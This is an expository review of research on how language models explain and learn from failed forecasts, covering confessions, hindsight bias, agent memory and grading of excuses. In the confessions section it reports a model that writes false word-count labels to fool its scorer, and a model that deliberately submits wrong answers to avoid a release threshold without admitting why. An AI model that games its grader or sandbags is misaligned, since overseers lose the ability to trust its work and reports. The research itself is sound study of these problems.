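For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 82.5%, the gain is 0.075 / 0.25 = 30%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11 to 37%. They were also more useful than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

About 5 to 15% of the explanations misled every model that used them to make a prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue toward four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men, so that principle cannot have been the whole reason for its first choice.

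Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, got much less favorable results when they asked models about their general behavior. Twelve models predicted, for example, how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions barely correlated with what they did (0.04). When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. Their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behavior just as well (0.28). The models' statements about themselves seemed to come from a general theory of AI assistants, much as Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people use general theories to explain their own choices.

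Models did consistently predict rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent. This resembles the self-serving gap between how a model explains its own failures and how it explains another forecaster's, although these models were predicting their own behavior and had no known failure to explain.

The last two studies are compatible because Mayne and colleagues asked for the reasons behind one decision based on a short list of facts, while Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a model does something, which it can estimate from general information about AI models. A model may therefore give a useful answer when a user asks which of five facts in a briefing mattered most for the 85%, but if the user asks whether it tends to be overconfident, it will probably describe AI models in general, with a slight adjustment in its own favor.

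### False memories and bad forecasts

A model cannot name an error as the cause of its failed prediction if it believes the error is true. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) examined one such cause, faulty memory, through external tests of what models remembered about past events. In the paper's opening example, a model correctly recalls that Anna Sawai won an Emmy but gives the wrong date for the ceremony. A model can also remember the wrong winner.

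The researchers gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 1,300 questions from the betting site Polymarket that closed in 2023 or 2024. For each question, the model gave a probability and, if it remembered the outcome, stated it. The researchers then found the ten most similar questions about other events and checked how well the model had remembered those.

Models did worst on questions where they had misremembered similar events. Compared with recalling the right outcomes but getting some details wrong, misremembering all ten similar outcomes went with a Brier score about 0.20 higher (worse), or about 0.02 per outcome, and remembering none of them went with a score about 0.07 higher. The analysis compared models on the same question, so the question's difficulty does not explain the difference.

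This is good evidence of where errors occur, but it does not prove that false memories cause them. A model trained on little text about a state's politics might be wrong about both the state's past votes and its next one, without the first error causing the second. The resolved questions had also closed before or around the time the models' training data ended, so the models may have recalled some results instead of forecasting them.

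Bhaskara and colleagues also tested questions whose outcomes weren't yet known. They compared these forecasts with market prices instead, although a forecast can differ from the market and still be right. Better memory of similar events went with forecasts closer to the market price on two of three measures, and the third showed no clear link.

Changing one input could test whether this association is causal. Suppose a model, asked separately about a similar bill, answers that it passed last spring, when it actually died in committee. The experimenter adds the correct result to the briefing and runs the forecast again. If the average forecast falls from 85% to 60%, the correction affects the forecast. But the added fact might lower any forecast, including one that never relied on the false memory. The experimenter would also need to give the fact to a comparable model that has no memory of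 the earlier bill. If that model's forecast falls by much less, the false memory probably contributed to the first model's error.

Asking the model why it was wrong might not uncover this cause. The model could answer that it had overestimated party unity and still treat last spring's bill as a successful precedent. In the merger study, GPT-5 found no invented facts behind the 100 worst errors. This offers only limited reassurance, because that forecasting model received prepared information, while Bhaskara and colleagues' models had to rely on memory.

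A narrower question, such as "How sure are you that the earlier bill passed?", may reveal more than "Why were you wrong?" In Bhaskara and colleagues' data, models gave less extreme probabilities when they misremembered an outcome than when they remembered it correctly. Ashuach and colleagues also found their small private signal on factual questions, which depend on memory.

### Training a model to confess

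Developers can also try to train models to be candid. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and an admission never lowers the reward for the main answer.

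In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect honest confessions to score higher than false ones. If a false confession would fool the scoring model half the time, an honest one scores higher on average as long as the scoring model can verify it more than half the time. That should be easy, because an honest confession can point to the exact place where the answer broke the rule.

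One experiment trained a model using a scorer that was bad at counting words. Users asked for text in which, for example, sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences regardless of their real length, and the scorer increasingly accepted these labels even when they were false. The same scorer graded the model's confessions about whether it had followed the instructions, yet the confessions became more accurate during training, until they reported nearly all of the model's violations.

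OpenAI reports that, averaged across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke an instruction and did not confess it in 4.4% of cases. This figure appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher.

A confession can admit a fault without explaining it. In one test, the model read that a score above 50% would prevent its release, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Barak and colleagues found that training seemed to make confessions worse on this test. When they inspected the confessions, they found that the model usually admitted to submitting wrong answers but not to doing so to stay below the limit. Confessions were also often less useful than the model's written reasoning for detecting whether a hint had influenced an answer. A confession reports whether an answer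 followed the rules, and an answer influenced by a hint can still follow them.

The main limit of confessions is that a model cannot report an error it has not detected. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. Barak and colleagues add that a model may honestly answer every question it is asked and still not reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

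A model can give an 85% forecast that fails without breaking any instruction. If the user had told the model to check for pending amendments and it hadn't, a confession would have a good chance of revealing this. But if the model had based the 85% on an earlier bill that it wrongly remembered as passing, it could honestly report that it had broken no instruction.

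## How knowing the outcome changes the account and the lesson

A model usually knows about the amendment dispute by the time it explains why the bill failed to pass by 30 June. A passing mention of amendments in its briefing can then look like a clear warning, and its 85% forecast can look careless, even if neither did in May. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a known outcome as more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result rather than by what was known at the time.

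### Hindsight bias and outcome bias in people

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments on hindsight. Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes without knowing the result. Four other groups read the same account with a final sentence presenting one of the outcomes as true, a different one for each group, so three of these groups read a false ending.

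Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. For a Gurkha victory, the corresponding averages were 21.3% and 38.4%. In all 24 comparisons across the events, students rated an outcome as more likely if they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important to the students. They had read that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, those who believed the British had won rated this detail's relevance at 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. For the same reason, a model that has just read about the amendment dispute could overrate the mention of amendments in its briefing.

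Some increase in the estimate may be reasonable, because an outcome can teach people about events of that kind. In Fischhoff's example, a judge who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four such wars properly raises the estimate after they win another. But the students were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

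Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of the second experiment, with 890 participants, and two failures. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found the bias whether people had given an earlier estimate or had to imagine one.

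In Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), undergraduates read about medical decisions and gambles and how each had turned out. They understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the result gave them no evidence about the quality of the reasoning. They still rated the thinking as better, and the decision maker as more competent, when the result was good. The first of the five experiments had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

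Hindsight bias conflicts with several of the experts' excuses. A forecaster who thinks the delay was obvious all along cannot also claim that nobody could have foreseen it. A self-serving forecaster should therefore show hindsight bias mainly after successes, when it makes them look perceptive, and much less after failures. A model that shows it equally after both is not making excuses, but it will attribute its failures to overlooking warnings that were never clear.

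### Later knowledge in a model's judgments

In 2024, Almeida and colleagues repeated a study of hindsight in judgments of legal responsibility, using language models instead of people. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports that hindsight had much larger effects on the models than on people. Those models are now several generations old, but in 2026 Matsuura and colleagues found that newer models' judgments also shifted when given a patient's complete timeline, including what happened later.

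The outcome can influence a model even if nobody states it. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, compared different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients. Four models read each description and chose among 50 groups of diagnoses. They were right 25.4% of the time when they read the hospital's records of the patient's arrival and earlier health. Accuracy rose to 39.7% with a summary that one of the four models had written from the hospital's later notes, and to 45.3% with the history in the discharge summary, which doctors write once they know the diagnosis.

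Deleting the names of diagnoses from every description left these gaps unchanged. Other words still pointed to the answer, such as "melena" (black stools caused by bleeding in the gut). The gaps may overstate the effect of hindsight, because the arrival records left out what patients told the doctor at the bedside, which may have included some of the telling symptoms. Still, someone who writes a briefing on the bill in August also risks revealing the outcome through their choice of details. Mentioning the amendment dispute, out of everything that happened in May, already hints at how the vote went.

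An auditor can catch the most obvious cases of hindsight by comparing dates. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) defines "hindsight reliance" as a decision that explicitly relies on evidence not yet available at the time. If a model made its forecast on 3 May and later writes that it should have given more weight to a dispute that began on 10 June, it may sound self-critical, but it is relying on hindsight in this sense.

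Knowledge of the outcome can also come from a model's training. In *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), a model reads a headline from 28 July 2020 about a government loan to Kodak for making drug ingredients and judges whether the news is good for Kodak's stock. It answers "good" with complete confidence, and the stock rose 318% the next day. We can't tell from the answer whether the model reasoned that a loan helps a company or remembered the widely reported surge.

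*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) offers a way to separate a model's memory of a period from its inferences from the data. Fifteen models read monthly snapshots of the US economy from 2005 onward, each containing only figures already published at the time, and predicted the direction of the market. Jia measured how much more often each model predicted a fall during 11 crisis months, such as those after September 2008, than during three calm years. The models saw the same figures both with and without the date. The date adds no economic information to the figures, so a larger gap in the dated version suggests that the model is drawing on what it remembers of the period.

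Adding the date widened the gap between crisis and calm in all six models from 2026, in four of the five from 2025, and in none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. In one version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6, the gap grew by 23.7 percentage points. Jia also put false dates on the figures, five and a half years away from the true ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's pessimism followed the false dates, and its gap was 49.5 points larger when Jia sorted its answers by those dates than by the true ones.

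The models may have remembered only that late 2008 was a bad time, not each month's result, but a forecaster in September 2008 would not have known even that. Jia tested predictions of direction, not stated probabilities, so the size of the effect on a forecast like 85% is unknown. It is also unclear why newer models are more affected, since they differ from older ones in both their training methods and the period their training text covers.

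Telling a model to disregard what it knows works poorly. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that models often drew on later events even when the prompt set an explicit cutoff date. Jia cites another study that found a 52% performance gap between models given such instructions and models that did not have the knowledge.

Testing a model only on events after its training ended avoids this problem, if the tester knows when training ended. By Jia's measurements, the dates when the models' working knowledge of the market ended were spread over 22 months. These dates were up to eight months earlier than the developer reported, though one model's knowledge appeared to extend a month past its reported date.

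### Why a recollection cannot replace a stored forecast

People tend to remember their forecasts as better than they were. *Postdiction* describes how, after President Nixon's surprise visit to China, people overestimated how well they had predicted that the United States and China would restore relations. Researchers could show this only because they had the original predictions.

A language model in a fresh session has no memory of its original prediction. If a user asks in July what probability it would have given in May, it can only work out a plausible answer, already knowing the outcome. Suppose it answers 60% when its actual forecast was 85%. Its Brier score would then be 0.60² = 0.36 instead of 0.85² = 0.7225, so a bad miss would look moderate even though the model offered no excuse.

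In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested how well a model can work out what it would have answered without a piece of information. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 descriptions of 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Some descriptions included the person's race and gender, and others left both out to show what each model actually decided without that information.

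The table shows the average distance between each model's answers and those it gave without the information. Distance is measured in log odds of a "yes", so 1.34 means the odds differed by a factor of nearly four.

| What the model was asked to do with the race and gender it had read | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore them | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Consider only a version without them, placed later in the conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |
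| Answer as if it had not known them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Asking a model what it would have said therefore gave the worst match to the answers it was supposed to reproduce. The instructions partly reduced the models' favoritism toward particular groups, but they made the match worse.

Unlike a person, a model can send the same question to a copy of itself that has never seen the information it is supposed to ignore. Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool for doing this. GPT-4.1 used it 35% of the time when asked to decide as if it had not known the person's race and gender. Its messages to the copy never mentioned race or gender outright, though 18% of the messages contained "he", "she" or a similar giveaway. The models usually accepted the copy's answer, and when they overruled it, the bias was at least visible.

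These experiments concerned race, gender and the user's opinions, not the outcomes of forecasts. The method should also work for forecasts if the copy is given the original May briefing rather than a later one, has no access to news from after that date, and finished training before the vote. If twenty such copies give an average forecast of 83%, while the model that has been given the outcome estimates that it would have forecast 60%, the outcome accounts for the 23-point difference.

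The user can also guard against outcome bias by showing a blind copy the briefing and the 85% forecast, without the result, and asking how sound the forecast is. If the copy rates it reasonable and the informed model rates it reckless, the informed model needs to justify that rating with something other than the result.

Copies of the model are still weaker evidence than a record of the original forecast. The 85% forecast may have come from a version that the developer has since replaced, or from search results that nobody saved, and one run can differ from the average of twenty. Only a stored record shows what the model predicted and what reasoning it wrote in support. If a system saves both, along with the date and the documents the model used, the model doesn't have to reconstruct them.

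### A sound choice that fails by chance

Outcome bias does more damage when a model acts on its judgment of past decisions. Many AI agents now write lessons after completing a task, and the software stores these lessons and shows them to later sessions. If a good decision fails through bad luck, the agent may write that the next session should decide differently.

Nakayashiki tested this in October 2026 with 11 models and 256 invented situations. Each involved a routine task, such as making a backup, and a choice between two tools that cost the same. In a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, one tool had succeeded 80 to 93% of the time and the other 50 to 70%.

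The experiment had three steps:

1. The model read a scripted account of an earlier run, in which an agent chose the more reliable tool because of its record, and the tool failed with a temporary error.
2. The model wrote a lesson from that run. The instructions came from ReasoningBank, a published system for agent memory, which uses one set of instructions after a success and another after a failure.
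3. A fresh session of the same model read the log, the result of the earlier run and the lesson, then chose a tool for the next run.

The right choice in the last step was nearly always clear. In one situation, the better tool had succeeded in 309 of 365 runs and the other in 196. One more failure would lower the better tool's rate from 84.7% to 84.4%, still far above the other's 53.7%.

Even so, the fresh sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. The rate was 0.4% when they were given an irrelevant note instead of the lesson, and also 0.4% when they were given a lesson the model had written from a version of the run in which the better tool succeeded. All these sessions had the same log and the same reported failure, so the difference came from the lesson. But the lesson had this effect only in combination with the reported failure. When sessions were given the same lesson but told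 that the earlier run had succeeded, they chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time.

In the backup example, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should switch to the other tool immediately if the first one fails. This is sensible advice within a single run, but the fresh session applied it to a new run, in which nothing had failed yet, and started with the worse tool. In another situation, Grok 4.7 went further and rejected the reasoning behind the sound choice: "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check." Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a correct lesson: "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)." Nakayashiki did not count how often the lessons took each form.

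### Which models learned from bad luck

As the table shows, the models differed greatly in how often they chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance. The last two columns are for lessons written under changed instructions.

| Model | Irrelevant note | Lesson, original instructions | Lesson, told to judge the decision | Lesson, same instructions after success or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
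| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
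| Average of all 11 | 0.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Each model read lessons it had written itself, so the figures cannot show whether Qwen 3.8 Max writes worse lessons than Claude Opus 5.5 or follows its own too readily. General gullibility does not explain the results. Nakayashiki also planted a note with an unexplained instruction to use the worse tool. Kimi K3 never followed it and Grok 4.7 did so in only 4 of 1,024 answers, yet lessons in their own words misled both models.

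In half of the situations, the log included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. Switching after a failed run was a mistake in those situations, but a failed run still raised the rate of wrong choices by 4.2 percentage points more with the lesson than with the irrelevant note. In the other half, which had no such statement, the difference was 18.1 points. Not every switch in that half was a clear mistake, because it was reasonable to suspect that the tool was still broken.

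To reduce the problem, Nakayashiki first added three sentences to the instructions for writing lessons, telling the model to judge the decision only by what was known before the outcome, that one outcome does not prove a decision right or wrong, and to propose a different action only if the decision had been unsound. This lowered the average rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. The other change was to use the same instructions after successes and failures and to let the model write that nothing needed to change. That lowered the rate to 3.1%, though the experiment can't show which half of the change was responsible for the drop. Neither change had much effect on Mistral Large 4.

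Both changes carry a risk that the experiment did not measure. A model encouraged to write that nothing needs to change might miss a sign that a tool has become less reliable, and none of the failures in the experiment was such a sign.

### Refusing a true plea of bad luck

In this experiment, bad luck was the correct explanation. The choice was not a mistake, and the remedy Grok proposed made the next choice worse. But Tetlock recorded bad luck among the experts' excuses, and a reviewer who has learned to distrust excuses might prefer Grok's lesson to Claude's because Grok's admits a fault and proposes a remedy.

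The models also erred in the opposite direction from the experts. Tetlock's hedgehogs learned too little from their failures and nearly enough from their successes. Nakayashiki's models drew false lessons from bad luck but hardly any from good luck. After a lucky success with the worse tool, they went on to choose that tool only 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% with an irrelevant note.

The instructions may explain this difference. After a failure, ReasoningBank prompts the model to reflect on why the run failed and how to prevent it, which assumes that the agent did something wrong. A user who asks a model what it will do differently after one failed forecast makes the same assumption. However, the cases also differed in that the scripted agent gave a reason only when it chose the better tool.

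A false lesson would cost a forecaster accuracy too. If an event's true chance is b and the forecaster states p, the expected Brier score is

b(1 − b) + (p − b)².

The second term measures how much stating the wrong probability worsens the expected score. Suppose bills that the model gives an 85% chance of passing do pass 85% of the time. One of them fails, and the model writes a lesson that it should allow more for delays. If it then gives similar bills a 70% chance, its expected score worsens from 0.1275 to 0.15. The change would look like humility, but it would make the model's forecasts less accurate.

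A model should usually learn only a little from one failed forecast. If 85 of its last 100 similar forecasts came true, one more failure lowers its success rate to 85 in 101, or 84.2%. That would justify changing its confidence in such forecasts by less than one percentage point, unless the failure revealed something specific, such as a procedural rule the model hadn't known about.

### Memory built from many resolved forecasts

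A forecasting system can reduce the influence of luck by drawing its lessons from many questions at once. *ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for AI agents that search for evidence and then give probabilities. The system sorts questions into narrow types and keeps a separate memory for each. One part of each memory lists factors that help predict the outcome, with common ways of misreading them. The other holds advice on turning evidence into a probability, such as when to be less confident.

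Each week the system updates these memories using questions that have resolved. The agent studies each question again with evidence from after the event and writes new reasoning that would have supported the actual outcome. A model then compares the new reasoning with the original and notes what the agent missed, what it relied on too much, and whether it was too confident. The system combines these notes across questions of the same type before it revises the memory, so a recurring mistake should count for more than a single surprise.

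For example, an agent predicting an app's rank in a download chart might rely on the app's famous name and good reviews. Those hardly change from week to week, so they are a poor guide to short-term movements. A useful memory would direct the agent to recent changes in rank, new advertising and what competitors are doing.

Chang and colleagues tested the system on two collections of real forecasting questions, Prophet Arena and FutureX, covering subjects such as sports, technology and finance. They compared it with the same agent without any memory, and with Reflexion, an earlier method in which a model writes a reflection on each result and reads the relevant reflections before later forecasts. Every method could learn only from questions that had already resolved.

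Their version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so on a yes-or-no question it is twice the score used for the bill. The averages below cover the second to fourth weeks and leave out the first, which the researchers used to choose a setting.

| Agent and questions | No memory | Reflexion | ForecastCompass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Prophet Arena | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.078 |
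| GPT-5-mini, FutureX | 0.218 | 0.189 | 0.175 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prophet Arena | 0.212 | 0.202 | 0.116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FutureX | 0.245 | 0.231 | 0.195 |

ForecastCompass did best in all four cases, and on Prophet Arena it cut the error roughly in half. Reflexion helped much less, and for GPT-5-mini on Prophet Arena it made no real difference. ForecastCompass still helped, though more modestly, over six further weeks of FutureX questions, where GPT-5-mini scored 0.227 without memory, 0.220 with Reflexion and 0.196 with ForecastCompass.

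Looking back with later evidence explains only part of ForecastCompass's advantage over Reflexion. When the researchers let Reflexion use the second line of reasoning too, its four-week average for GPT-5-mini improved from 0.150 to 0.138 on Prophet Arena and from 0.203 to 0.198 on FutureX. ForecastCompass reached 0.075 and 0.187, so most of its advantage seems to come from how it organizes and combines the lessons.

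A model can also benefit from lessons that aren't about its own failings. GPT-5-mini made better forecasts with a memory built by Gemini 2.5 Flash than with none, and Gemini 2.5 Flash likewise improved with a memory built by GPT-5-mini. Much of the memories' content is probably general knowledge about types of question, which any forecaster could use. A model may therefore improve without accurately explaining why its own forecast failed.

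The second line of reasoning is meant to find support for what happened, so if a sound 85% forecast fails by chance, the agent will still find reasons why the event was never going to happen. Chang and colleagues recognize that looking back can produce hindsight bias and overconfidence, and they rely on combining many questions to filter them out. Unlike Nakayashiki, they did not test their system on failures known to be bad luck.

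One experiment shows what can happen if a system learns too much from a few outcomes. GPT-5-mini revised its FutureX memory different numbers of times using the same initial week of questions, and the memory was then tested on the following week. Without memory, the score for that second week was 0.310.

| Rounds of revision | Score on the questions it learned from | Score the following week |
|---|---|---|
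| 1 | 0.213 | 0.254 |
| 2 | 0.217 | 0.221 |
| 3 | 0.187 | 0.270 |
| 4 | 0.190 | 0.308 |

On FutureX, further revision after the second round improved forecasts for questions the system had already studied but worsened forecasts for new ones. By the fourth round, almost all the benefit of having a memory was gone. On Prophet Arena, new forecasts kept improving until the third round, so the best number of rounds varies, and a single week is a small sample. Still, the FutureX pattern is what we would expect if the later rounds were explaining chance events from the first week. A system that judged its lessons by how well they explained past failures would have kept the third or fourth version and made worse forecasts for the next week.

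## How a grader should treat claimed extenuating circumstances

A forecasting system that learns from its failures needs a grader, a person or model that scores each forecast and rejects bad explanations of failure. After the bill misses its deadline, the model that gave it an 85% chance of passing in time might blame the amendment dispute, a search that returned nothing, or an unclear question. Each is a claimed extenuating circumstance, a fact the forecaster offers as a reason to count the failure less or not at all. Many such claims will be true. A few should change the score, but most should affect only what the model does next time.

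### The score comes before the explanation

The grader first calculates the Brier score from the stored forecast, the resolution criteria and the outcome. Once the grader has settled the outcome, a line of code can do this calculation. For the bill, the score is 0.7225.

The grader reads the explanation only after scoring the forecast, and gives it a separate mark. Its claims should be true and consistent with what the model wrote when it made the forecast. The grader can also check whether the model accepts the same excuse from other forecasters. The marks are separate because a model may accurately explain a terrible score or take credit for an excellent one that came from luck. If a good excuse improved the forecast's score, a model would gain by producing persuasive excuses, whether or not they were true.

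A grader has to take the forecast from a stored record rather than from memory. LeCompte reports that when Tetlock's experts recalled past forecasts, they overstated the accuracy of their own and understated the accuracy of other people's.

People who grade their own predictions without a stored forecast have a lot of freedom in how they explain failures. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of his 2005 book, Tetlock describes supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq who had predicted weapons of mass destruction and minimal resistance. By the spring of 2004, these predictions had not come true. Some supporters asked for patience, saying searchers would still find the weapons, or suggested that members of the old regime had moved them to Syria. Others admitted overestimating the arsenal but called it the right mistake. Still others argued that removing Saddam Hussein would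 bring enormous benefits in the long run.

If one of them had recorded a 90% forecast that inspectors would confirm a stockpile by the end of 2003, it would have scored 0.81. Asking for more time would have meant making a new forecast with a new deadline. The claim about Syria would have needed evidence from there, and the long-run benefits would have been irrelevant to whether inspectors found a stockpile.

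### What each excuse can change

The table applies this approach to the seven expert excuses.

| Excuse | What would make it valid | Evidence to ask for | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions not met | The question itself included the condition. | The stored question | Voids the question; otherwise only the lesson |
| Outside shock | A surprising event stopped an outcome that was otherwise on course. | Dated reports from before and after the event | The lesson |
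| Close call | A small, specific change would have reversed the result. | Vote counts and records from people with no forecast at stake | The lesson |
| Off on timing | The event happened late, and the forecast had allowed for that. | Stored probabilities for later dates | The score for those later dates |
| Unpredictability | No forecaster does better than the base rate on such questions. | Other forecasters' records | The lesson |
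| Right mistake | The user had asked for caution instead of a probability. | The original instructions | The lesson |
| Bad luck | Similar forecasts come true about as often as stated. | A long record of forecasts | The lesson, which may be to change nothing |

If the question had been "If the leadership schedules a vote in May, will the bill pass by 30 June?", it would be void for every forecaster without a May vote. The actual question had no such condition, so the model's 85% forecast should already have accounted for the possibility that no vote would take place in May. Suppose the model now explains that it thought passage was 95% likely with a May vote and 10% likely without one. The grader can calculate that the model must have given a May vote a chance of (0.85 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or about 88%, and ask what evidence supported that figure.

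Suppose a model gave a bill an 85% chance of passing, the bill failed, and the model blames a banking crisis that took up the whole of June. The grader should check that the crisis happened and that it stopped the bill. If the bill had already lost its majority in May, the crisis made no difference. Even if the crisis did stop the bill, the score stands, because the remaining 15% was there to cover surprises, though the model may have little to learn about party politics from the failure.

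A forecaster who gave a bill an 85% chance of passing might ask for partial credit if it fails by two votes. If the grader counts a near miss as half a success, with an outcome of 0.5 instead of 0, the forecast's score improves from 0.7225 to (0.85 − 0.5)² = 0.1225. But a forecaster who knows about this rule should also change its forecasts. If a bill has a 60% chance of passing, a 20% chance of narrowly failing and a 20% chance of failing badly, the forecast with the best expected score is now 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.70. The forecaster would then tell users that the bill has a 70% chance of passing while believing the chance is 60%.

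The right-mistake excuse raises a similar problem. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, suggest that intelligence agencies keep their estimates neutral but offer the politicians who oversee them a choice of value-weighted scores, which penalize some errors more than others. If a forecaster aims for such a score, its probabilities will shift. Suppose the penalty is w times as large when the event happens. For an event with a true chance of b, the best forecast becomes

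wb / (wb + 1 − b).

If an analyst believes the chance of an attack is 10%, a score with a weight of 6 would reward answering 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 40% to be safe. A user could still choose between forecasters by their weighted scores, as long as the forecasters aim for the ordinary Brier score.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, recommend logarithmic scoring when missing a catastrophe would be especially harmful. The penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If a disaster strikes, a forecaster who gave it 1% gets a penalty of 4.6, and one who gave it 10% gets 2.3. Their Brier scores would be much closer, at 0.98 and 0.81. The logarithmic score also rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe.

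### Fair credit for an event that comes late

A forecaster can earn credit for a near miss on timing by giving probabilities in advance for several dates. Tetlock and colleagues used such forecasts from 1988 and 1997, in which experts gave the chance that a country would become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. These probabilities are cumulative, so they cannot fall as the period gets longer.

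Here are three invented forecasts for the bill, which passed on 12 July.

| Forecaster | By 31 May | By 30 June | By 31 July | By 31 December | Score for June only | Average of all four scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident of June | 20% | 85% | 92% | 95% | 0.7225 | 0.193 |
| Unsure of the date | 10% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 0.2500 | 0.076 |
| Expects the bill to die | 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 0.0025 | 0.384 |

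The forecaster who expected the bill to die scores best by far on the June question alone, but worst over all four dates, because the bill passed in July. The forecaster who was confident of June recovers some credit over the four dates without making any excuse, but still scores worse than the one who admitted being unsure of the date. If the bill had never passed, the averages would have been 0.628, 0.451 and 0.009, so a forecaster who claims "it will still happen" gets that credit only if the bill later passes.

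The grader has to choose the dates in advance, because adding more dates after 12 July would favor the forecasters who expected the bill to pass. The four scores also come from one bill, so they shouldn't count as four independent tests.

Stored probabilities can also refute a model's claim that it always expected a bill to pass and was merely unsure when. If the model had given 85% for passage by 30 June and 86% by 31 December, it left only a 1% chance of passage in the second half of the year. If it gave only the June figure, the grader can store its new claim that the bill will pass by December as a separate forecast.

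Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs argued that his questions covered too short a period to show the long-term trends they had identified. But Collins points out that the hedgehogs' ideologies differed so much that only a few of them could be right about those trends.

### "Nobody could have known" and "we were unlucky"

A model that gives a bill an 85% chance of passing and later writes that nobody can predict a legislature is contradicting its own forecast. Suppose half of all such bills pass and nobody can tell which ones will. Then the best forecast was 50%, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecast of 85% has a worse expected score of 0.25 + (0.85 − 0.50)² = 0.3725. The grader can therefore treat the excuse as an admission of overconfidence.

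There are two exceptions. If 85% of similar bills pass, a forecaster with no special insight could have honestly given 85%. The claim may also be only that nobody could have foreseen the particular cause, such as the banking crisis. This is compatible with an 85% forecast, and the grader should treat it as a claim about an outside shock.

A claim of bad luck contradicts nothing, and the grader can hardly test it for one forecast because, as Tetlock and Mellers note, a single case can refute only forecasts of 0% or 100%.

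With more forecasts, the grader can calculate how much bad luck the plea requires. Suppose a model has made 20 independent forecasts at 90%, and 6 failed. If the model was perfectly calibrated, the chance of exactly k failures is

C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k forecasts out of 20. The chances for 0 to 5 failures add up to 98.9%, which leaves about 1.1% for six or more. Four or more failures would have a chance of about 13%, so a grader should not make much of four.

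The grader also needs to consider how likely the result is if the model is overconfident, because a chance of 1.1% under perfect calibration is not the chance that the model is well calibrated. If events the model rates at 90% happen 70% of the time, exactly six failures have a 19% chance, compared with 0.9% under perfect calibration, which makes them about 22 times as likely for the overconfident model. That is strong evidence against bad luck unless the grader had very good reason to trust the model beforehand.

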